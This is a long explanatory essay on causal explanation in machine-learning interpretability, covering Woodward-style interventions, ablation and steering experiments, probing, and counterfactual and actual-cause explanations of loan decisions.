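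Physically impossible interventions are a harder problem. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physically possible way to change the moon's pull on the oceans and nothing else. Moving the moon with another massive object, for example, would also expose the oceans to that object's gravity. Woodward replies that an intervention counts as possible if we can describe it coherently and have a well-grounded theory that predicts its result. The tides meet this condition because we can use Newton's theory to calculate what they would do if only the moon's pull changed.

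This reply does not help much with causes such as race and gender. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have argued that causal claims about such factors are defective or unclear, because we can't say clearly what manipulating them would involve. This difficulty partly disappears with a model, since an engineer can change the gender entry on a loan application and leave the other entries alone. The result shows how the entry affects the score, but not how the applicant's gender affected the income and savings that also appear on the form.

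### Are edits to activations proper interventions?

Setting unit A to 10 in the adding network meets all four of Woodward's conditions, more surely than any drug trial could. A no longer depends on the inputs, and the edit changes nothing else directly, so any change in the output has to come through A. If the researcher runs the same input with and without the edit, no hidden difference between the two runs can account for the result.

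Some experiments on activations don't fully meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention. Adding 3 to A instead of replacing it is a soft intervention, because A still varies with the inputs. Comparing edited runs on harmful prompts with unedited runs on harmless ones repeats the barometer mistake, because the kind of prompt determines whether the edit is made and also affects the model's output by other routes. Copying a whole layer from another run is a poor test of a claim about one concept, because it also copies everything else the layer represents.

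Researchers often test whether a unit matters by setting its activation to zero, a method called zero ablation. Sometimes no input would make the activation zero. Woodward's conditions for an intervention still allow this, because they don't require the new value to be one that normally occurs. Setting the activation to zero is also possible in his sense, because the weights determine what the output would be, just as Newton's theory determines what the tides would do if the moon's orbit were different. Zero ablation can therefore be a proper intervention, but it may still be a poor guide to what the network does with ordinary inputs.

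Suppose unit A has an activation of 4 for true sentences and 6 for false ones. Another unit, G, computes 3 − A and turns negative results into zero, so it is inactive for every sentence. The output is A + 5 − 10G, which is 9 for true sentences and 11 for false ones. If a researcher sets A to zero, G becomes 3 and the output falls to −25. The experiment correctly shows that A affects the output, but for a true sentence, 30 of the 34 points of the drop come from G, which is active only because the researcher set A below its normal range.

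*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) provides a way to measure how far such an edit goes. For a pair of inputs, one true and one false, it puts the midpoint of the unit's two normal activations at 0 and the activations themselves at 1 and −1. Setting the unit to a value v then amounts to a "dose" of

2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the difference between the two activations. For unit A, with a true sentence as the input, m is 5 and Δ is 2, so setting it to zero is a dose of 5, five times as far from the midpoint as either normal value. Zero is neutral only when the midpoint is itself zero, and the paper reports that units specialised for a task rarely rest there.

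The choice of zero does not always matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares setting selected units to zero with setting them to their average activation. The losses in accuracy on grammar tests were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999) for Llama, Mistral and three other models, but the correlation was only 0.541 for the older GPT-2. The two edits were nearly the same in the first five models because average activations were very close to zero, which was often not the case in GPT-2. Researchers can check a unit's normal activations before deciding whether zero is a sensible value.

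*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and lists alternatives: the unit's average activation, its activation on a different input, or the constant that least harms the model's performance. Each choice corresponds to a different what-if question. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), results also depend on how researchers measure the change in output and which inputs they use for reference, and researchers often leave these choices implicit.

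*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) still uses zero ablation but limits the conclusion it draws. It examines attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, and treats a large loss of performance only as evidence that the model needs them "under complete removal". This seems the right way to report the result, because it specifies the intervention and does not assume that smaller changes would have proportionate effects.

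### Normal values in abnormal combinations

Taking replacement values from real inputs does not remove the problem. Suppose that when the activations of two units are plotted against each other, they always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first input into a run on the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each value is normal on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce abnormal states for almost any shape of region. They also found abnormal states in practice with three common methods of editing activations.

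Many of these states are harmless, because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Others activate parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs, which Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and then add the average difference between the classes to the activations for class B. The network now classifies both of their class B inputs as A. For one of them, however, the entire effect comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input, so the edit gives the expected answer without showing how the network normally recognises class A.

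A hidden pathway is an objection if the researcher wants to explain how the network produces its ordinary outputs, but not if they only want to show that editing certain activations can control the output.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how often edits succeed for the wrong reason. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and switching them off revealed which edits had relied on them. One method, distributed alignment search, uses training to find the edit that best produces a desired answer. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways pushed units outside their normal ranges. The share was generally lower on a grammar task. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an edit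 moves activations from normal did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen reran successful edits while keeping later units within their normal ranges, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of the successes from standard methods depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the grammar task, where the figure was about 30% when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the direction it would normally have found.

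However, the check rarely detects abnormal combinations of units that are each within their normal range. When Liu and Chen tried it on the planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes that involved units outside their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination was abnormal. The standard edits in the study also did not include setting units to zero, so the 0.8% figure does not support zero ablation.

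## Arguments for and against requiring causal explanations of models

Philosophers make a strong and a weak claim about causal explanation. The strong claim is that every explanation of why or how something happens must be causal. The weak claim is that causal explanations are best for many purposes, which allows for other kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens and many philosophers of mechanism make the strong claim about science in general, at least in some extended sense of "causal", while Woodward's theory is compatible with the weak one. The "gold standard" wording of 2023 falls between the two claims because it ranks causal explanations first without denying that other kinds exist. The 2025 wording is a form of the weak claim.

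### The case for a causal standard

The case for requiring causal explanations has five premises. An explanation should cite what made a difference to the outcome, help people control the outcome, and answer what-if questions. People explain man-made things by showing how they work. Finally, researchers can make exact changes inside a network, so they can test causal claims about it.

Strevens has a detailed account of difference-making. When a rock breaks a window, fundamental physics describes influences on the path of every splinter. Most of these affect how the window broke but not whether it did, so Strevens removes them from the explanation.

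Geiger and colleagues count both "manipulation and control" and answers to what-if questions among the virtues of causal explanations. The two usually go together, because someone who knows how the output would change with a unit's activation also knows which unit to alter. Control is a benefit of many causal explanations, but it is a poor test of whether something is an explanation. An engineer who finds that adding one sentence to every prompt halves a model's errors has gained a lot of control but can answer only one what-if question. Conversely, Newton's theory explains the tides even though nobody can move the moon.

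Geiger and colleagues also report a "wide consensus" that causal or mechanistic explanations have a privileged status when people explain how an artefact works. They cite Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, whose tradition deals mainly with the life sciences, so the citation is weak support for a claim about artefacts. People also explain artefacts by their purpose, as when they say that a smoke alarm has a test button so that its owner can check the battery. Purposes explain less about a network, though. The bank wanted accurate scores, but nobody chose the steps the network uses to compute them.

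One argument for requiring causal explanations relies on researchers' ability to manipulate models exactly. Neuroscientists often have to settle for correlations because they can't change a brain so exactly, and interpretability researchers have less excuse for doing so. Exact manipulation makes causal claims easier to test, but it doesn't show that they explain more than other claims do, because a claim can be easy to test and explain very little.

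Together, these premises support the weak claim. The strong claim needs another one, that only causes can make a difference or answer what-if questions.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

Research on probing supports the premise about difference-making. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A high score does not show that the network uses the information. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed that probes can beat chance even on meaningless labels, and Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode properties they don't need for their task.

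In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how well BERT then predicted words. They started with an ordinary probe, which guesses the property from weighted sums of the activations. Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. They removed all variation along these directions, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until the latest probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

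Any damage to the activations might make BERT's predictions worse, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer, with the scores from always guessing the most common label in brackets.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy, % | Words predicted correctly, % | After random removal, % | After removing the property, % |
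|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

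Probes identified phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than guessing, yet BERT did no worse when that information was removed. By contrast, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five.

Elazar and colleagues checked whether they had removed the right information by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for every property except fine-grained parts of speech, where it came close, and grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. For grammatical relations, the method had evidently removed other information too.

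Elazar and colleagues also conclude that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much BERT uses the property (the rank correlation was 0.085). The evidence for this is weaker, because the study covers only six properties and the number of dimensions removed varies widely. For grammatical relations, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much harm. Subtracting the harm done by random removal raises the correlation to about 0.6, but with six properties, one that large could easily arise by chance.

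The argument for a causal standard doesn't depend on the correlation, however. One property that a probe can read but the model doesn't use is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read. Even the result for phrase boundaries needs qualification, because the method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and BERT might use the boundaries before the last layer. In a harder version of the task, where BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing the boundary information from the middle layers reduced accuracy a little.

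The harder version also let researchers answer what-if questions that they could not answer with a probe. Without coarse part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

### Directions that do not steer

In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, hoping to make a concept more prominent in the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, investigated why this often fails with directions that identify the concept well. They measured a concept's expression as the total probability that the model assigns to words associated with it. For small additions, they showed that

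change in expression ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the addition affects the output overall. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half but only 0.01 when q is 1 in 10,000. A small addition will therefore do little to make a model mention volcanoes in a tax form. Alignment, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether the addition favours the concept's words over other words.

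Shafran and Geva tested the formula on four language models and 50 concepts. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could make the model express the concept less. They then retrained ordinary probes to use only high-capacity directions. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, while accuracy at detecting the concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Before retraining, the probes had relied partly on directions in which changes barely affect the output.

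*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found much the same with conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases steered poorly and introduced refusals and repetition, but the average of four separate probes did give control.

The best direction for promoting a concept also varied from text to text in Shafran and Geva's experiments. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two texts were almost unrelated. A claim that a direction controls a concept therefore has to specify which texts and layers it holds for.

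Failure to steer a model with a direction doesn't show that the model ignores it, because the direction may still carry information the model needs. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a Llama model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with a balanced accuracy of 62%, against 50% for guessing. None of 29 ways of steering corrected them. But erasing the probe's direction from the activations lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did no harm. Liu interprets this as evidence that the direction overlaps heavily with ones the model needs to answer at all.

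*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires three conditions, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. A probe can read the property from the pattern, removing the information makes the model perform worse, and inserting the information from another run can make the model misrepresent its input. Probing shows only that the property is readable, and testing the other two conditions requires interventions.

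### Mathematical explanations

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Stefan Buijsman objects that causal explanation is the wrong way to explain neural networks because they are mathematical objects. He points out that the same network can run on many computers. Causal processes occur in each computer's chips, but someone who asks why the network refused a loan isn't asking about chips. If a chip fails, that machine may produce a different answer, but the network stays the same.

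Some explanations of networks seem to be purely mathematical. Buijsman draws on Marc Lange's idea of explanation by constraint, in which something has to happen because mathematics rules out the alternatives. For example, a mother cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children, however she hands them out, because 23 is not divisible by 3.

One of Buijsman's examples is a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about definitions of fairness. Suppose a bank wants its network to approve the same share of applicants from two groups. It also wants equal approval rates among those in each group who would repay, and equal rates among those who would not. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, a the approval rate among these people and b the approval rate among the rest. The group's overall approval rate is

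pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

If a and b are the same for both groups, their overall approval rates differ by

(p₁ − p₂)(a − b)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that would repay. Say these are 80% and 60%, and the network approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. It then approves 76% of one group and 62% of the other. The gap closes only if both groups repay equally often, or if the network approves good and bad risks at the same rate, which would make it useless to the bank.

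Tracing the activations would show how one network came to miss one of the bank's three targets, but the formula shows why every possible network must miss one. This is a serious counterexample to the strong claim, and it also counts against the "gold standard" wording, since the non-causal explanation is better here. It counts less against the weak claim, because the formula explains a limit on all possible networks, whereas Geiger and colleagues mainly want to explain the behaviour of particular ones.

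Buijsman's other example is less convincing. Large networks have enough weights to memorise their training data, yet they often do well on new data. One theory is that late in training, they discard details that don't help with prediction. Buijsman regards this as explanation by constraint, because every learning method must trade off compression against prediction. But a phase of training is an event with effects, so at least part of the explanation looks causal.

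Defenders of causal methods can accept that networks are mathematical objects and still ask what-if questions about them. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley have extended such questions to mathematics itself. They work out what would follow if a mathematical truth were false by considering the impossible situation that most resembles the actual one. What-if questions about networks seldom require impossible situations, because running a network on a different input is just another calculation. Buijsman finds that changes to a network's inputs, internal values or training data can meet all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention, provided that "depends on" replaces "causes".

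This reply faces a problem with the direction of explanation, as Hempel's account did with the flagpole. Some programs calculate the smallest change to a loan application that would raise its score to 0.5. If the answer is an extra £4,000 of income, then "had the score been 0.5, the income would have been £4,000 higher" seems as true as the reverse, but the score doesn't explain the income. Buijsman answers that a program runs its steps in a fixed order, so overwriting the score mid-run leaves the income unchanged. The fairness formula has no such order, and Buijsman accepts that its direction of explanation must come from something else.

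Researchers can therefore keep intervening on networks in the same way, whether or not they call the results causal. But the reply weakens the original argument, because if mathematical facts can also answer what-if questions, the premise about such questions supports any explanation that shows what an outcome depends on, not only causal ones.

### Computational explanations

A related objection is that explanations of what a system computes need not be causal. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing machine: what it computes and why this suits the task (the computational level), the steps it follows (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (the implementation level). Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi argue that explanations at the computational level are genuine but describe formal dependencies,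 not causal ones. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver regard such explanations as incomplete sketches of mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar dispute in neuroscience, where Mazviita Chirimuuta has defended computational models as explanations that do not describe mechanisms.

An adding network illustrates Rusanen and Lappi's point. It returns 9 for the inputs 1, 3 and 5, and also for 5, 3 and 1. We can explain why the order makes no difference without mentioning a cause: the network adds its inputs, and the order of numbers never affects their sum.

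However, the answer assumes that the network adds, which researchers have to test. In one of the adding networks, unit A sums the first two inputs and unit B copies the third. Suppose both units turn negative totals into zero. For the inputs −1, 3 and 5, the network correctly returns 2 + 5 = 7. For 5, 3 and −1, unit A computes 8, unit B turns −1 into 0, and the network returns 8. The order now matters, and explaining why requires the internal steps. The formal explanation works for positive numbers, but someone who had only that explanation would not know where it stops working.

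Geiger and colleagues suggest another reply, based on Thomas Icard's argument that an algorithm can be represented as a causal model in which each step sets a variable that later steps use. The causal account can then cover Marr's algorithmic level without referring to hardware. It still doesn't cover the other half of the computational level, the question of why adding was the right thing to compute. The answer depends on the task, so experiments on the network's activations can't settle it.

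### Judging methods by their usefulness

Some researchers now doubt that explaining models should be the goal at all. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems it considers critical to making artificial general intelligence go well, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal that is hard to measure directly.

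*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if these fail. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called probes "really boring" but said they work.

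Pragmatists can accept that the best explanations are causal and still hold that a method can be valuable without explaining anything. Liu's medical study supports this view. A probe that estimated whether an answer was correct helped to decide when the model should decline to answer, even though steering could not correct the mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe ranked the right one higher about 61% of the time, which is modest but better than all five standard measures of uncertainty that Liu tried.

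Joshi and colleagues reply that causal analysis can help researchers judge when success on a proxy task will carry over to new conditions. For example, the unit D described earlier copies an adding network's first input and has no effect on the output. If the first input varies much more than the others, a monitor that reads D will predict high outputs well. If the second input later begins to vary more, the monitor will start to fail, and researchers could not have predicted this from its earlier accuracy. A researcher who had set D to 1,000 and seen no change in the output would have known not to rely on D.

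A pragmatist could also discover the problem by testing the monitor on more varied inputs, which might be easier than working out what D does. But the pragmatist would have to guess in advance how the inputs might change, and knowing the mechanism helps with that. The two approaches are also closer in practice than the debate suggests. Steering is an intervention, so pragmatists still rely on causal evidence, even though they don't insist on building an explanation from it.

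### Causal explanations and other explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be causal, but that being causal is not enough. They first require a valid explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, and then ask what makes some valid explanations better than others.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as the program that picks each token or a search tool the model can use. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect, and a falsifiable one makes predictions that could be wrong.

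The causal-mechanistic condition excludes three other kinds of explanation for how the loan network treats self-employed people. A statistical explanation might be that self-employment correlates with low scores in the records. An explanation by purpose might be that the network protects the bank from losses. An explanation by general law might be that networks trained on unrepresentative data reproduce its biases. All three could be true, but none describes the steps by which the network turns an application into a score.

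*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compiles explanatory virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and treats these virtues as signs that an explanation is likely to be true.

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the existing observations probable |
| Precision | It makes definite predictions and rules out many possible observations |
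| Prior probability | It is likely given background knowledge |
| Descriptiveness | It accounts for each existing observation separately |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for existing observations better together than separately |
| Power | The equivalent of descriptiveness for possible observations |
| Unification | The equivalent of co-explanation for possible observations |
| Consistency | It does not contradict itself |
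| Simplicity | It involves few entities, or has a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It succeeds with new observations |
| Falsifiability | It makes testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

They define most of these mathematically. Co-explanation, for example, is

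log [P(x₁, x₂, …) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …)]

where each x is an observation and each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose an explanation implies that two applicants will receive the same decision, but not which one, and that both decisions are equally likely. The probability that the bank refuses the first applicant is 1/2, and so is the probability that it refuses both. If the decisions were independent, the probability of two refusals would be 1/4. The ratio is therefore 2, and its logarithm is one bit.

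Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness in practical tasks as a kind of fruitfulness, which partly satisfies pragmatists. But a method that only predicts well would still not provide a valid explanation. For example, grouping a network's inputs into clusters may give a simple and testable summary of its behaviour, but it fails the causal condition.

Circuits meet that condition but have other weaknesses. Researchers usually study one circuit for one task, without explaining how it relates to circuits for other tasks, and they have few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore rate circuits poorly on unification, co-explanation and lawfulness. They also acknowledge that explanatory virtues can conflict, for example when a more accurate explanation is less simple, and that researchers don't yet agree on how to measure simplicity.

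General laws fit awkwardly into this scheme, because an explanation that cites a law but no mechanism is not valid, yet citing a law is a virtue in an explanation that does describe a mechanism. The fairness formula would therefore fail at the first stage, despite being accurate, simple and true of every network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept this result because their definition is meant to cover only one field, and they say that other kinds of interpretability research can be useful too. Their view requires mechanistic explanations of networks to be causal, but someone who holds it can still reject the strong claim about explanation in general.

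## Explaining a single output of a model

A person who is refused a loan usually wants an explanation of that one decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a simple lending model as an example. The model adds the applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so the total is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, and the model refuses the loan.

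### The smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to produce a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that a bank, for example, could give such explanations without describing the inside of its model. They wanted the explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

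For this applicant, a balance of $30,000 would have been enough, and so would a salary of $100,000. To choose between such changes, Wachter and colleagues measure how far each one is from the actual input. They divide the change in each entry by that entry's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ from the median, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

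Here x is the actual input, x′ is the altered one, and k runs over the entries on the form. Suppose the MAD is $20,000 for salaries and $5,000 for balances. An extra $25,000 of salary is then a distance of 1.25, an extra $5,000 in the bank is a distance of 1, and any combination of the two that just reaches the threshold has a distance between those values. The change in balance is the smallest, so the explanation is "If your balance had been $30,000, we would have approved your loan."

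With a neural network, a program has to search for the answer. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input and y′ is the desired output. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from several random inputs can produce several different counterfactuals.

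The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. If the MAD for balances were $2,500, the extra $5,000 would be a distance of 2, and the bank would tell the applicant about their salary instead. Wachter and colleagues saw similar effects in a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Race is coded as 0 or 1 in the data, but when they used an ordinary squared distance, the search produced impossible values for it, such as 0.3 and −1. After they switched to the MAD and allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the counterfactuals for five students all changed the exam score but not earlier grades. The counterfactuals for the two black students also changed their race to white.

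### What the nearest counterfactual leaves out

The counterfactuals for the two black students show that the network's predictions for them depended on race, since changing race unnecessarily would have increased the distance from the students' actual data. The counterfactuals for the white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

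In 2023, the philosopher Sam Baron used Woodward's account of causation to assess how much causal understanding counterfactual explanations provide. On that account, an input is a cause if changing it alone could alter the output. Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always give some causal information, because they describe a change to the input that alters the output. If this change involves several entries, we can treat them as one variable, which is then a cause. But an explanation can omit other causes, because the search is only for the nearest such change.

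Suppose the lending model also added $25,000 for white applicants, and the refused applicant is black. Changing the race on the form would raise the total to $225,000, so race is a cause of the refusal. The applicant will still hear only about their balance if the bank's distance measure treats a change of race as larger than the change in balance. Baron imagines a bank that chooses its measure for this purpose. The explanation would be true, but it would hide the role of race, which is what the applicant most needs to know to contest the decision.

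Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one of causes and one of ordinary counterfactuals chosen because people could act on them. To make the list of causes, a program intervenes on every entry and every group of entries, trying all their possible values, and records which ones can change the decision. The lists are separate because some causes are useless as advice. For example, an applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their debts had been zero instead of $200,000.

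The complete list could be very long, since a form with 20 entries has more than a million possible groups of entries. Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible. The program also needs a rule for leaving out irrelevant changes. For example, changing an applicant's phone number and balance together can alter the decision, even though the phone number contributes nothing. The program could avoid this by recording a combination of changes only if no smaller selection of those changes would alter the decision.

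Even a complete list of causes may not fully explain an output. Buijsman argued in 2022 that explanations of models should follow Woodward's account, which also requires a generalisation connecting the causes to the outcome. The sentence about a $30,000 balance answers only one what-if question. An applicant who knows the formula can work out that a $5,000 rise and $4,000 of extra savings would also be enough.

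A formula for a large network may be too complicated for the person who asked for an explanation. David Watson and Luciano Floridi (2021) describe explanation as a cooperative game in which the players gradually refine an answer. The person asking sets limits on how inaccurate, complicated and irrelevant the explanation may be. In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) describes two patients with identical medical data who want to reduce their risk of diabetes. One doesn't want to eat less carbohydrate and the other doesn't want to eat less fat, so they receive different explanations. The model treats them identically, so their preferences can only determine which causes of its output are worth mentioning.

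### Changing the form and changing the applicant

The lending model treats salary and balance as separate inputs, and neither affects the other. In the applicant's life, however, a higher salary usually leads to a higher balance. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people save 30% of their salary:

balance ← 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. For this applicant, U is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If their salary rises to $85,000, their balance will rise to 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Writing the new salary on the form without changing the balance has a different result:

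| Change | Salary | Balance | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refuse |
| Someone alters the salary on the form | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | Refuse |
| The applicant's salary rises | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approve |

If the bank had told the applicant that a salary of $100,000 would have been enough, they might have waited for a rise of $25,000 when $10,000 would do. An applicant can also follow a counterfactual explanation and still be refused. If the model subtracted five times the applicant's debts, borrowing $5,000 would bring the balance up to $30,000, but the new debt would cancel the gain and the bank would refuse again.

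Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input, and they use Pearl's three-step procedure to calculate each action's effects. They tested this on 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as risky. Acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following their method with one type of model and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years, while under their method he would wait one year and borrow $800 less.

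These figures depend on whether Karimi and colleagues have the right causal model of the applicants, which they estimated by fitting linear relationships to the data. The figures also depend on a measure of difficulty that may not match what people find difficult. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 overview, reports a later proof that nobody can guarantee successful advice without the full causal model. However, a method that uses only information about which variables affect which others can find actions that are likely to work.

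Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out a causal model because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also wanted people to be able to check their own data for mistakes. If the bank has mistyped the applicant's balance, correcting it changes nothing else on the form, so the simpler calculation is the right one.

When a loan applicant asks "Why did the model refuse me?", the answer depends on causes in the model, which the bank can test exactly. The answer to "How can I get the loan?" also depends on causes in the world, which the bank can only estimate. A good answer to the first question can therefore be bad advice on getting the loan. That alone doesn't refute the claim that the best explanations of models are causal, because the claim concerns the first question.

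### Actual causes and what the listener knows

Suppose the bank also refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment, and the applicant has one. Raising the total to $225,000 would no longer be enough to get the loan, and neither would paying the judgment. If something counted as a cause only when the refusal would not have happened without it, neither the low total nor the judgment would be a cause, even though each was enough for the bank to refuse the loan.

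Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" for such cases. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. There are other values x′, and a set of other variables W (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and W had kept its actual values.
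3. No smaller selection of the facts meets the second condition.

The low total and the judgment together meet all three conditions, so the pair is the cause and each is part of it. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version, each is a cause in its own right, because W may take values that it didn't actually have, provided, roughly, that the outcome still occurs when X keeps its actual value. With the judgment cleared, for example, the refusal depends on the low total.

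The two versions can disagree about discrimination. Suppose there is no court judgment, and the model adds only $10,000 for white applicants. Changing the black applicant's race on the form would raise the total to $210,000, which is still too low. Under the 2015 version, race is not part of any cause, because any set of inputs that can change the decision can still do so with race removed. Under the 2005 version, race is a cause, because if the balance had been $28,000, the total would have been $215,000 for a black applicant and $225,000 for a white one, so race would have changed the decision. The 2005 version seems more useful to someone who wants to contest the decision.

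Another approach is to divide the responsibility when an outcome has several causes, as when both rain and a sprinkler wet a lawn. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that changes variables together as well as separately, and averages each variable's contribution over every possible order of changes. When we compare the applicant with one who has neither the low total nor the judgment, removing either problem first makes no difference, and then removing the other changes the decision, so each gets half the responsibility. The method also gives more weight to unusual causes, so lightning counts for more than oxygen in explaining a forest fire.

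Halpern and Pearl define explanation separately from causation, relative to what the listener knows. In their 2005 definition, the listener must already know that the outcome occurred. The proposed explanation must be a cause of the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible where the explanation is true, though at this stage it may include superfluous facts. A further condition rules out any explanation if part of it would be enough. Finally, the listener must consider the explanation possible without already knowing it is true.

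An applicant who knows that their total is too low, but not that there is a judgment against them, learns nothing from hearing about the total, so the judgment is what explains the refusal to them. The low total explains it to a bank clerk who knows only about the judgment. A more general version of the definition covers listeners who are unsure how the system works, so an explanation can include the lending formula. The definition allows for pragmatic views of explanation because the listener affects which causes are worth citing, but it doesn't make causation depend on the listener.

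### When one component takes over from another

A cause can also prevent a backup from doing the same job, which philosophers call preemption. Take an adding network with a backup unit, K:

A ← x₁ + x₂

K ← x₁ + x₂ − A, or 0 if this is negative

output ← A + K + x₃

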